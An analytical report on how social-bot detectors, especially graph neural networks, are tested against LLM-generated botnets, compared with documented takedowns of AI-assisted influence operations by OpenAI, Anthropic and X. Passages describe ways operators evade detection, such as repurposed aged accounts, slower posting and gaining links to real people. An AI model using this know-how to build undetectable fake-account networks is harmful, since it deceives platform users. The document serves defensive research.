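Researchers test graph detectors much as Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested theirs. They generate a network of bots, mix it with real accounts and count the detector's mistakes. A poor score may mean that the bots are hard to detect, that the detector's training data lacked real accounts like those in the test, or that its threshold suited a different mix of bots and humans.

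### What a fair test controls

A detector trained and tested on accounts from the same dataset can score well by picking up on how researchers collected them, as Hays and colleagues showed. Testing on a different dataset removes that shortcut, but ordinary differences between datasets can then ruin the score. *Certainly Bot Or Not?* (2025) trained four detectors on TwiBot-20 and tested them on Cresci-2015 and MGTAB. The detectors ranked a random bot above a random human only about half the time, which is no better than guessing, even though nobody had disguised the bots for the test. A test on generated bots therefore needs a control in which the same detector is tested on ordinary bots mixed with the same real accounts. If it fails on both, the result is weak evidence about the generated network.

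A test can also be too easy if the generated bots differ from real accounts in some irrelevant way. To check for this in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the designers trained a classifier only on details that detectors aren't allowed to use, such as session length, and confirmed that it could not tell fraud from normal activity. For fake accounts, such details might include an account's age or number of links. The designers also built five versions of one detector, which kept between 0% and 100% of its signal, and required the test to rank them correctly. A test that can't do this can't be trusted to compare detectors whose order is unknown.

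Precision, F1 and accuracy change with the share of fake accounts in the data, so a test should use a realistic share. It should also report recall and the false alarm rate, which don't depend on that share. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of attacks on internet-connected devices, scored the same model on a natural mix of 163,513 harmless and 2.9 million malicious records, then on an even mix, to see which conclusions depended on the share of attacks.

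The choice of threshold can affect test results as much as the choice of detector. In one experiment in *CSC*, the same scores for the same TwiBot-22 accounts gave an F1 of 0.59 with a threshold chosen on separate validation data and 0.44 with the usual threshold of 0.5. To compare detectors fairly, a tester can set each one's threshold so that it flags the same share of confirmed real accounts, say 0.1%, and then measure how many fakes each one catches.

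Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many real accounts. Among 1,000 of them, a rate of 0.1% means one mistake on average, and a detector that flags none of them could still have a true rate of 0.3%. On the platform in the earlier example, where 1% of accounts are fake, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would cut precision from 90% to 75%. Tests with 1,000 real accounts, which are common in this research, cannot distinguish these two rates.

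The tester also has to state what the operator controls and whether the operator knows what data the detector was trained on. A test that changes only the bots' text doesn't measure how well the detector handles realistic links, and a test with a fixed set of bots doesn't measure how well it handles an operator who watches which accounts get removed and changes tactics.

### Earlier simulated botnets

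OASIS is a general simulator of social media in which language models control the accounts. Its designers did not set out to evade detectors, so it is a fairly easy test. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoBot, which is designed to evade detectors, but only by rewriting the posts of TwiBot-22 bots. It leaves their profiles and links unchanged. A GNN trained on the original data was right about 82.7% of the time on the original accounts and 80.5% after the rewriting. The drop was small probably because the GNN could still detect many bots from their profiles and links.

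A similar test in *CSC* replaced the posts of selected bots with human ones. The F1 score of the detector's text component fell from 0.92 to 0.68, while that of its graph component stayed about the same. This shows that a graph can compensate for well-disguised text, as long as the operator has not disguised the graph too.

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated whole accounts. Their dataset, BotSim-24, combines 1,907 real Reddit users from six news forums with 1,000 bots controlled by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. One detector that reads only text classified 50.8% of accounts correctly, below the 66% it would have reached by calling every account human. Graph detectors trained on other accounts from the same dataset were right between 73% and 90% of the time.

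Much of the graph detectors' success came from a gap in the simulation. Qiao and colleagues had collected the humans' posts beforehand, so bots could reply to humans but never received replies from them. A GNN can learn to spot accounts that no real person answers. On real platforms, some people answer bots. In samples of the same size, links from humans to bots made up 14.7% of the links in TwiBot-20, 2.4% in MGTAB and none in Cresci-2015. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some links in BotSim-24 to imitate human replies, two of the best graph detectors got worse at first, then improved once the reversed links were common enough to form a pattern of their own.

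The text result also depended on the detector. In a later experiment in *CSC*, a text classifier trained on part of BotSim-24 reached an F1 score of 0.99, even though the researchers had removed usernames and other details that might give the bots away. Its training and test posts came from the same model in the same simulation, so it might do much worse against bots that use another model. Neither result shows that text detection works or fails in general.

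### The GraphMind result

*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphMind, a system that generates bots whose follows and interactions resemble those of people. The researchers mixed 1,000 of these bots with 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20 and tested detectors trained on TwiBot-22. They conclude that the results expose "fundamental weaknesses in existing bot detection mechanisms".

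The table gives the reported accuracy of five graph detectors. GCN is a basic graph neural network (GNN) that treats all links alike, RGT is the attention-based successor to BotRGCN, and Simple-HGN is a GNN for graphs with several types of link.

| Detector | OASIS | EvoBot | BotSim-24 | TwiBot-22 | GraphMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% | 81.6% | 61.9% |
| GAT | 70.7% | 75.7% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
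| BotRGCN | 82.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 81.6% | 72.4% |
| RGT | 76.3% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Simple-HGN | 85.6% | 82.6% | 87.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% |

The GraphMind column shows results for the smaller of the two language models Bu and colleagues used. Accuracy was one to four points lower with the larger model. Across both versions, the detectors scored 60–77%, compared with 71–90% on the three earlier simulations.

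Part of this comparison is invalid. Bu and colleagues say they trained the detectors on TwiBot-22 before testing them on each simulation, but the BotSim-24 figures are identical to those in *BotSim*, where the detectors had trained on BotSim-24 itself. The highest score in the table, 89.9%, therefore comes from a detector that had already seen bots from the same simulation, unlike the detectors tested on GraphMind.

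Other figures also look wrong. Bu and colleagues tested four simpler detectors that use only profile data. Three of them have exactly the same accuracy and F1 score on EvoBot as on GraphMind, which is very unlikely for two different sets of bots. GAT also has identical results on EvoBot and the larger GraphMind version. These may be copying errors, but they make small differences in the table hard to trust.

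The TwiBot-22 column is more informative because it shows how the detectors do on the kind of data they trained on, where they score only 74–82%. GAT and RGT do about as well on GraphMind, and the other three do 6 to 20 points worse. Even this comparison understates how well the detectors do on GraphMind, because bots are a minority in TwiBot-22. Labeling every account human would be about 71% accurate on TwiBot-22's standard test accounts but only 50% accurate on GraphMind, where half the accounts are bots.

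It is possible to estimate how the detectors would do on an even mix of TwiBot-22 accounts. Zeng, Peng and Li, in *Proactive Bot Detection Based on Structural Information Principles*, report that BotRGCN had a precision of 74.8% and a recall of 46.8% on TwiBot-22. With bots making up 29% of the test accounts, this implies a false alarm rate of about 7%. On an even mix, BotRGCN would then be right about 47% of the bots and 93% of the humans, or

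(47% + 93%) / 2 = 70%

BotRGCN's 72.4% on GraphMind is slightly better than that. The same calculation for RGT gives 63%, compared with 73.5% on GraphMind.

Zeng and colleagues also tested detectors directly on even mixes of TwiBot-22 accounts, training each detector on one community and testing it on others. BotRGCN scored about 76% and RGT about 78%. These detectors had also trained on even mixes, which probably helped. GraphMind's bots are a little harder to detect than ordinary ones by these figures, and slightly easier by the earlier estimate. Both comparisons are rough because GraphMind's humans come from a different dataset, but neither supports the idea that a realistic network defeats detectors that otherwise work well.

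Bu and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing two versions of their own botnet. Three graph detectors were right 86–88% of the time on the version without the parts of the system that shape its network, but only 69–74% of the time on the version with them. Because both versions were tested with the same detectors, the drop of about 15 points is good evidence that a realistic network makes simulated bots harder to detect. With those parts, the simulated bots are roughly as hard to detect as the bots in TwiBot-22, which suggests that earlier simulations made bots look easier to catch than they are.

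The setup also helped GraphMind, because it learned from the behaviour of humans in TwiBot-22, the same dataset from which the detectors learned which accounts to call human. The test therefore assumes that an operator can study the detector's training examples. This is realistic for detectors trained on public benchmarks, but a platform can train on private data that no operator can see, such as declined friend requests.

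### How human the network is

Bu and colleagues also argue that GraphMind's network looks human by the usual measures. Its average distance between accounts is 4.77 links, compared with 4.7 for Facebook. But the Facebook figure comes from a 2011 study of the whole platform, which then had 721 million users, and GraphMind has 1,000 bots. Path length grows with the size of a network. In a random graph of *n* accounts with *k* links each, the average distance is roughly

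ln *n* / ln *k*

With 20 links per account, this gives an average distance of about 2.3 for 1,000 accounts and 6.8 for 721 million. Two random GraphMind bots are as far apart as two random people on Facebook, although Facebook had about 700,000 times as many accounts. That is a long distance for a group of 1,000. To check whether it is unusual, the bots should be compared with follow networks of about 1,000 real accounts, or with a configuration model that keeps each bot's number of links.

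The clustering comparison has a similar weakness. Among accounts with fewer than 20 links, GraphMind's clustering falls within Facebook's range, while that of the earlier simulations does not. But Bu and colleagues measured clustering by treating one-sided follows as mutual, whereas Facebook friendships require both people to agree. They acknowledge that their comparison with human networks is largely qualitative, and that the approach breaks down above about 2,000 accounts because the language model can no longer process the whole network. This limit is only modestly reassuring for platforms, since a campaign could still use several small networks.

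### Links with real people

A more serious limit is that Bu and colleagues define follows only among GraphMind's bots, with none linking them to the TwiBot-20 humans in the same dataset. They concede that a botnet "often remains structurally isolated from the broader social graph" and suggest that detectors could use this isolation. SybilRank would put all 1,000 bots at the bottom of its list, because no attack edges would carry trust to them.

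GraphMind could still do harm, because a real operator would try to connect its accounts to an audience. But the experiment left out attack edges, the connections between fake and real accounts, which are the part of the graph that an operator finds hardest to fake. Neither the detectors in the test nor the methods that depend on attack edges could use them as evidence. A more realistic test would connect the generated bots to real accounts at a rate that researchers have measured, such as the 26% of sybils' friend requests that people accepted on Renren. Repeating the test at several rates would show how many attack edges each detector can tolerate.

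Such links could have a large effect on GNNs. *BoCloak* (Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single human follower was enough to mislead BotRGCN in 81.5% of cases. The figure comes from counting the links of existing TwiBot-22 bots that BotRGCN had classified. It shows how strongly human followers are associated with missed bots, but not that adding one would change how BotRGCN classifies a given bot.

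If a detector gives a lot of weight to a human follower, it matters who the follower is. Facebook's SybilEdge gave little weight to people who accept every friend request, but a GNN given only the label "human" cannot make that distinction. Testers can check for this weakness by measuring recall separately for bots with and without human followers, because a high overall recall may come entirely from bots that no human follows.

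### Training against simulated bots

Researchers can make a detector more robust by generating bots it would otherwise miss, labeling them correctly, retraining the detector on them and repeating the process. Kong and colleagues did this for four rounds, training the generator on the detector's classifications and the detector on the generator's latest text. Their final detector averages the classifiers from all the rounds. On the original TwiBot-22 accounts, its F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.42 for the detector they started with. The newest classifier alone scored 0.46, so including the earlier ones helped.

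The gains were much smaller on other data. Accuracy rose from 37% to 44% on Cresci-2015 and from 50% to 53% on TwiBot-20, where calling every account a bot would score 56%. The simulated bots gave the detector more varied examples of the problem it was already trained on, but didn't make it able to recognise bots in general.

The detector's F1 score against the newest bots from the generator it was training against also fell, from 0.85 to 0.55 after four rounds, with little change in the last one. A platform that retrains in this way should therefore test the detector on bots generated to evade its latest version, because scores on the previous round's bots will overstate how well it will perform.

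Kong and colleagues changed only the text. Zeng and colleagues' system, SIAMD, also simulates how bots' interactions might develop and retrains a graph detector on the altered network. To test SIAMD, they had two language models, Llama 2 and ChatGPT, rewrite the posts of bots in TwiBot-20 and change some of the bots' links.

| Detector | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
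| SIAMD | 90.7% | 81.8% | 9.0 points |
| RGT | 86.6% | 74.5% | 12.2 points |
| BotRGCN | 85.8% | 73.3% | 12.5 points |

Hardening therefore reduced the damage by about a quarter. SIAMD was also more accurate to begin with, so it ended about seven points ahead of RGT. But the bots were not modified specifically to beat SIAMD, and an operator who could test accounts against it might evade it more often. The two language models are also several generations old.

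Zeng and colleagues also ran the harder test, on a new population. They split part of TwiBot-22 into ten communities, trained detectors on one and tested them on each. SIAMD's published average is 84%, compared with 79–80% for the three best alternatives. These averages include tests on the same community used for training, where nearly every score was between 95% and 100%. Without those tests, SIAMD averages about 82% and the others 76–78%. SIAMD's lead is still about five points, which is probably the best evidence that training on simulated behaviour helps with unfamiliar accounts. However, all ten communities come from one dataset, so they share its labelling method and errors.

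### Limiting what neighbours can do

The other main approach is *robust aggregation*, which changes how a GNN combines information from neighbours. Message passing usually relies on averages, which a few links to real people can pull down. If a bot has five neighbours with suspicion scores of 0.8 and gains two with scores of 0, the average drops to 0.57. The median stays at 0.8 and changes only when at least half of the neighbours are misleading.

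The median also ignores a minority of neighbours when their evidence is correct. It doesn't help a real person whose few followers are mostly spam accounts, since the misleading neighbours are the majority. Robust aggregation protects against bad links when they are a minority, but a few can outnumber the good links of a small or new account.

*RABot* filters out links that look spurious before the GNN combines information from linked accounts. The full system raised the accuracy of four GNNs by an average of 1.5 to 3 points across three datasets, and removing only the filter lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points. The filter also did better than deleting the same share of links at random, so it finds links that mislead the detector. But the researchers split each dataset at random into training and test accounts, and no operator was trying to get links past the filter, so the experiment shows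 only that it handles ordinary noise.

The detector in *Certainly Bot Or Not?* estimates how far to trust an account's profile data, text and links as separate kinds of evidence. When it can't judge their reliability, it moves towards a neutral starting point and reports more uncertainty. The researchers tested it on MGTAB by adding random links between humans and bots. At the highest level of added links, its accuracy fell by about two points, and it was more accurate than the four rival methods were at the lowest level.

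This is a good result against random links, but an operator would choose whom to approach, and links to some people would mislead the detector more than links to others. The method's uncertainty estimates may be more useful. On data unlike its training set, where all the detectors were close to guessing, the method reported high uncertainty for bots, while an ordinary version of the network was often confident. A platform can have a person review uncertain cases, but it would have no reason to review a confident mistake.

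Neither result guarantees anything about a cleverer attack. *AGNNCert* (2025) describes a defence whose verdicts are guaranteed to survive a limited number of added links, using fake-user detection as an example. It divides the graph into many parts, classifies the account separately using each part, and takes a majority vote. If every link belongs to only one part, one added link can change at most one vote. Suppose 45 of 60 parts vote "bot" and 15 vote "human". The operator could add up to 14 links, chosen by any method, and the vote would still be at least 31 to 29 for "bot".

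However, each part contains only some of the links, so each vote uses less evidence than a single classifier would have. The defence also guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so if most votes wrongly classify an account as human to begin with, the same guarantee applies to that error.

A defence can also combine the votes of several detectors without dividing the graph. Orenstein (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, reports that a combination of several language models kept 86% accuracy against attacks that adapted to it. The combination does not use a GNN, so the result may not carry over to graph detectors, but few graph defences have been tested against adaptive attacks.

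A certified limit is most useful together with limits on how fast accounts can gain links. At Renren's acceptance rate, an operator would need about 58 friend requests to gain the 15 attack edges that could overturn the vote in the example. If the platform let a new account send 20 requests a day, this would take three days. At 20 a month, it would take about three months, which would give the platform more time to see how many people declined the account's requests.

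## Checking laboratory results against documented takedowns

Researchers who test a detector know which accounts are bots, because they generated the bots or have labels for them. Public takedown reports cover only accounts that someone caught, and seldom describe their links in enough detail to run a detector on them. These reports are still a useful check on laboratory results, because they show what exposed the networks and how well the fake accounts had connected with real people.

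### Clues from outside the graph

In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described fox8, an early network that relied on a chatbot to write its posts. Its 1,140 Twitter accounts promoted suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer found them by searching for tweets containing "as an AI language model", a phrase from chatbot refusals that the accounts had posted by accident. The accounts replied to and retweeted one another in a dense cluster, so their coordination was visible, but software for recognising machine-written text could not tell them from people. This kind of search finds only operators who don't read what their bots post, so fox8 is poor evidence about careful operators.

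Investigators with a warrant can see links that outside researchers can't. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts on X, many of them posing as Americans. According to the department, the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the software and Russia's security service, the FSB, ran the accounts. The department also seized two internet domains used to register accounts, and X suspended the remaining accounts. Email addresses at the same private domain link two accounts even if they never interact, but a public follow graph doesn't show that link. The department did not assess the network's reach, and the number of accounts it searched may not be the size of the network.

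Companies that sell access to AI models see a different part of an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used its Claude model, including one in which a French advertising agency filled about 70 fake news websites. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic took as a sign of coordination. The sites also shared one hosting setup, which tied them to a single operator.

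This case fits the TeleTwin results, in which close timing exposed campaigns that posted together. The French agency had also adjusted the tone of each article for a different region, so searching for exact copies might have missed the articles, but comparing their meaning would probably have matched them.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Their operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location. One group had produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, which OpenAI then found on X. Matching a post to the session that produced it is stronger evidence of who made it than anything in a social graph, but it only works for text or images that came from the company's own model.

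Investigators also depend on each other for leads. Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

None of these reports attributes the discovery to a graph neural network or trust tracing. The platforms may still use these methods, as Facebook has, without saying which method found which accounts. The takedowns therefore don't show whether a detector with 85% accuracy on a benchmark would have found any of the networks.

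### How the accounts were connected

OpenAI describes the links between accounts most fully for the second Chinese group, which it calls "Tech and Tariffs". The operators criticised American trade and technology policy on X. OpenAI was also watching a separate set of X accounts whose supposed owners falsely complained that ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not connect them through its own records.

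OpenAI connected the two sets of accounts through their activity. Accounts that made the false complaint reposted a message that one of the banned ChatGPT users had generated. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours. This would normally be weak evidence, because many strangers quote the same popular post. OpenAI therefore checked every account that had quoted it, and all of them appeared inauthentic. An item that only suspicious accounts engaged with is stronger evidence of a connection, for the same reason that co-activity methods give more weight to rare web links.

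The check depends on OpenAI's judgment of what looks inauthentic. The accounts dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times, as is true of many real new users. X had independently suspended all of them, which makes a mistake less likely. OpenAI was more cautious about a third link. One of the accounts had posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had also used, but the company said this was not enough to connect the two operations.

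Takedown reports rarely give follower and following counts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives them for one X account from an Iranian operation. The account followed 895 others in January 2025 and had 157 followers. OpenAI doesn't say who the followers were, so some might also be fake.

A high follower count can be just as hard to interpret. Focus Lens News, an account from another operation in the same series of reports, had 17,000 followers. It dated from November 2014, had posted under a different name for three days and had then been silent until mid-2024. OpenAI thought this was typical of a stolen account that someone had repurposed. If so, the operator got thousands of existing follows without persuading anyone. Trust tracing would be vulnerable here, since it assumes that each attack edge is hard to obtain. The rule that leaves out recent accounts would not exclude this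 one either, because of its age. A sudden change of name and subject would be a better clue than the account's place in the graph.

For the French network, Anthropic reports that the first followers of the sites' X accounts were mostly fake personas tied to the Democratic Republic of Congo. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the network's posts, and most of them were created in June and July 2025, when the websites were also new. An analyst who looked only at follower numbers could have mistaken this for a new outlet gaining Congolese readers. Checking when the followers had joined X would have raised doubts, though real people can also join a platform in large numbers at once, as Brazilians did on Bluesky.

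### Did OpenAI and X report the same campaign?

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X said 200 of the accounts were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". The posts claimed data centres were raising household electricity prices, and some included AI-generated cartoons of operators getting rich.

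This closely resembles the campaign OpenAI had described in June. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) points out that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report. X's screenshots also show #capacityauction, one of the hashtags OpenAI had listed for the campaign. The term refers to an auction in which a power grid operator buys future generating capacity, and few people would choose it to reach ordinary voters.

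The two companies were therefore probably describing at least some of the same accounts, though neither has confirmed it. Shared images alone would be weaker evidence, as OpenAI's caution about the earlier Chinese operation suggests, but here an obscure hashtag, the platform and a narrow subject also match. The overlap doesn't show that the people OpenAI banned ran the whole farm. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, and X named no operator. Anyone counting Chinese campaigns against American data centres should treat these reports as one campaign until there is evidence of a second.

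Darren Linvill co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, which keeps data from suspended X accounts. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill searched for #capacityauction and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 accounts had received no engagement, and each of these had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill concluded, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers."

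The search supports a slightly weaker conclusion because it found about 30% of the 200 accounts, and the rest may have used other hashtags. The posts it found averaged 1.5 per account, although each account posted two or three times, so some of their posts probably lacked the hashtag too. Posts with no likes or replies may still have had a few readers, but there is no evidence of a sizable audience, and OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views within days.

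X left out most of what a reader would need to check its claim. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or the engagement they received. X also didn't explain how it had connected 200,000 accounts to each other, or what the other 199,800 were posting. If X was wrong about 5% of the accounts, it misjudged 10,000 real people, and nobody outside the company can check this without the account names.

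Both companies also have an interest in the subject, since OpenAI is backing large data centres in the United States and X shares an owner with an AI company. Linvill found some of the accounts, so there is no reason to doubt that they existed, but the companies' interests are a reason to be careful about what the accounts imply for the wider debate. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) quotes Linvill saying in June that the hub hadn't found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort, and that China's bots weren't talking much about the topic. Local opponents of data centres may share the same news stories about electricity prices as the fake accounts did, so a co-activity network built from web links could put both in one cluster.

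### How far the campaigns spread

Disclosures often rate a campaign's reach from 1 to 6 on the *Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution. A 1 means the campaign stayed within a single community or platform, and a 6 means it triggered a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* places activity on several platforms without meaningful engagement at the low end of Category 2. A 3 means that content broke out among real users on several platforms, a 4 that it reached the mainstream media, and a 5 that prominent people amplified it.

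The scale measures how a campaign spread, not how many people it persuaded. It is useful here because breaking out requires real people to pass on the campaign's content, and a generated network can't supply those people.

Anthropic put the Kenyan campaign in Category 1. Its operator used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets that praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and attacked the opposition ahead of the 2027 election. Anthropic reports that the activity stayed within fake accounts and what it calls "local influences" on one platform, without reaching any real people. "Local influences" probably means influencers, because the report says Kenyan agencies commonly pay influencers to push a message. If so, the network may have included real people's accounts as well as sybils.

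At least one real network therefore ended up roughly as isolated as GraphMind's bots. Trust tracing would presumably have ranked the Kenyan fakes low, but this would have done little for a platform because hardly anyone was reading them. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts or their follows, so nobody can test this on the real graph.

The table shows seven operations from 2026 disclosures, with the number of fake accounts or personas in each report.

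| Operation | Fake accounts or personas | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets | Not given | 1 |
| French agency's fake news sites | More than 320 accounts | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts | 2 |
| Campaign directed by UAE officials | About 300 accounts | 3 |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Not given | 4 |
| Iranian false journalists | 7 personas, plus comments | 4 |
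| Russian false think tank | 1 named persona | 5 |

The first five ratings are Anthropic's and the last two are OpenAI's. Seven cases are too few to establish a correlation, and companies choose which ones to publish. But among the operations whose size is known, the two most successful relied on a handful of personas, while a network of about 1,000 fake accounts stayed in Category 2. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and a vendor selling influence has a reason to inflate them.

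The ratings are rough. Anthropic gave a 3 to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh whose videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried them. That sounds like a 2 by OpenAI's description. It is safer to treat a one-category difference between two companies' reports as no difference.

Low ratings may also reflect early discovery. Anthropic points out that it sees operations while they are still producing content, before social media platforms do, and that it stopped several before they could build an audience. A campaign that had reached nobody when its operator was banned might have reached people if it had run for another year.

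### False journalists and a false think tank

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the two operations at the bottom of the table. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the company rated them 4 and 5, and that they were the first high-impact campaigns it had disclosed. None of the five operations in its May 2024 report scored above 2.

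The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and pitched their articles about the conflict with the United States to online publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Because the same people pushed similar themes through both channels, this comparison is better than one between different campaigns.

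An editor who accepts an article gives a false journalist access to all of the outlet's readers at once. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. At the 26% rate at which people accepted sybils' friend requests on Renren, a fake account would need to send more than 7 million requests to gain as many contacts. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because most followers of a news page never see a given article, but it explains why an operator might prefer to place articles through an editor rather than run many bots.

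The Russian operation ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI found that operatives appeared to control it through a fabricated identity. The centre recruited researchers in Latin America, who seem not to have known they were working for Russians. The operation mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. It produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

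Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) identifies this as the Category 5 case. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI could learn a lot from those reports, but people tend to overstate their success when reporting to a boss. Independent fact-checks and official denials are better evidence of reach, because the operators didn't write them.

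A graph detector would probably have missed both operations. The outlets were real, their followers were largely real and the centre's researchers were real people acting in good faith, so trust would rightly flow to them through the graph. Analysing the text might not help either, since much of the centre's published work seemed to be original research by its staff. The useful questions were whether a journalist existed and who paid the researchers. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had reported a separate Russian case of the same kind, in which ChatGPT accounts promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute.

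### Counting accounts that nobody announced

Takedown reports describe a few networks in depth and can't show how many others are active. Two Six Technologies, which sells analysis of foreign influence operations, tried to measure the whole population on X in *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. The study covers accounts that spread pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content without declaring a link to either government, and that either automate their posts or misrepresent who runs them.

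The study found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase. Over that period, the accounts halved their posting and posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. The accounts also used more images, and the median pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six.

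These changes would weaken detectors that rely on constant activity or a fast posting rate. Two Six attributes them partly to AI and to operators' wish to avoid the platforms' bot detection. That is plausible, but the counts don't establish the cause, because X may have removed the busiest accounts first. Slower posting also makes co-activity harder to detect, because there are fewer actions to compare.

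Two Six reports an average precision of 86% and recall of 83% across its models. If those figures hold for the whole population, the number of accounts flagged would be close to the true total. Out of 10,000 flagged accounts, 8,600 would be correct, and they would be 83% of a true total of about 10,400. The public summary doesn't explain how the company measured precision or how common such accounts were in its test data, but the company offers a full report on request.

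The count also looks hard to reconcile with X's announcement of 200,000 Chinese accounts, at least 18 times as many. Much of the gap could come from differences in what the two companies counted. Two Six included only accounts that persist over time and at least sometimes post openly pro-China or pro-Russia content, so it left out disposable accounts that push a single story and deep-cover accounts that discuss only another country's politics. It would have excluded the accounts Linvill found for both reasons, because X suspended them after two or three posts about American electricity.

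Most accounts in the Two Six data had almost no audience, with one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year were exceptions. They each had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17–22 engagements per post. In 2026, 72% of their posts were original, compared with 10% across all the inauthentic accounts, and they supplied much of the content that the others passed on. Some of their engagement came from those other accounts, so their real audience is smaller than it looks.

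In that network, perhaps one account in 500 has most of the contact with real people. A detector could find thousands of the minor accounts and achieve high recall, yet miss the few that have most of the reach. Laboratory tests usually count every missed bot equally. Weighting each one by its number of genuine followers would better measure what a detector prevents, although an outside researcher would first have to work out which followers are genuine.

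### Has anyone generated the follows?

No public record appears to show an operator using a generative network model to decide which accounts should follow which. In known cases, operators have mostly used AI for text, images, profiles, translation and software to manage accounts.

In a few cases, investigators saw enough of an operation that they could have found a graph generator, but the public accounts don't mention one. When the Justice Department acted against the Russian bot farm, the FBI and agencies in Canada and the Netherlands published an advisory on its software, which they call Meliorator. They write that its personas could follow other accounts and gain followers, but describe no model that generated a realistic graph. OpenAI read work reports in which the Chinese operators discussed how Facebook detects coordination and how to make engagement look organic. Anthropic saw the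 Malaysian platform's operators build their management software with Claude.

The work reports do support one assumption in the laboratory tests, that operators study the systems meant to catch them, though doing so didn't necessarily require a sophisticated graph. Many fake accounts disappear before they have any follows to arrange, and those that survive mainly lack real readers, whom a generator can't provide.

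The absence of generators from the other reports is much weaker evidence, because few investigators could have seen one at work. AI companies see the prompts sent to their models but not the follows between accounts. Platforms see those follows, though not the software that chose them, and X didn't describe the links in the farm it reported. A seizure or leak could reveal both the follows and the software, but those are rare. Operators also don't need a chatbot to run a graph generator, which is an ordinary program and sometimes based on a decades-old model. They can keep their language models private too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models.

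If public takedown reports don't mention generated follows, that is only weak evidence that operators don't use them. Suppose, using invented figures, that one operation in five generated its follows and that a public report on such an operation would mention this one time in ten. Any given report would then have a 2% chance of mentioning it, and the chance that ten reports would all omit it is 0.98^10, or 82%. If no operator generated follows, that chance would be 100%. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability that one operation in five generates its follows only from 50% to about 45%.

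The lack of evidence in the ten reports may mean even less than this suggests. The reports may not be a fair sample, because a network with convincing links would be harder to find and so less likely to appear in one. The 2026 campaigns run by AI agents add another complication, because agents that choose their own contacts could produce a lifelike graph without any operator designing it.

Platforms could provide better evidence by releasing the follow graphs of accounts they remove, without names or other identifying details. Researchers could then compare each network with groups of real accounts of the same size and age, and check whether its clustering and reciprocity matched a known generator's output too closely to be a coincidence. They would also learn how many real people had followed the fakes, which none of the disclosures above reports for a whole network.

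## Judging campaigns run by AI agents

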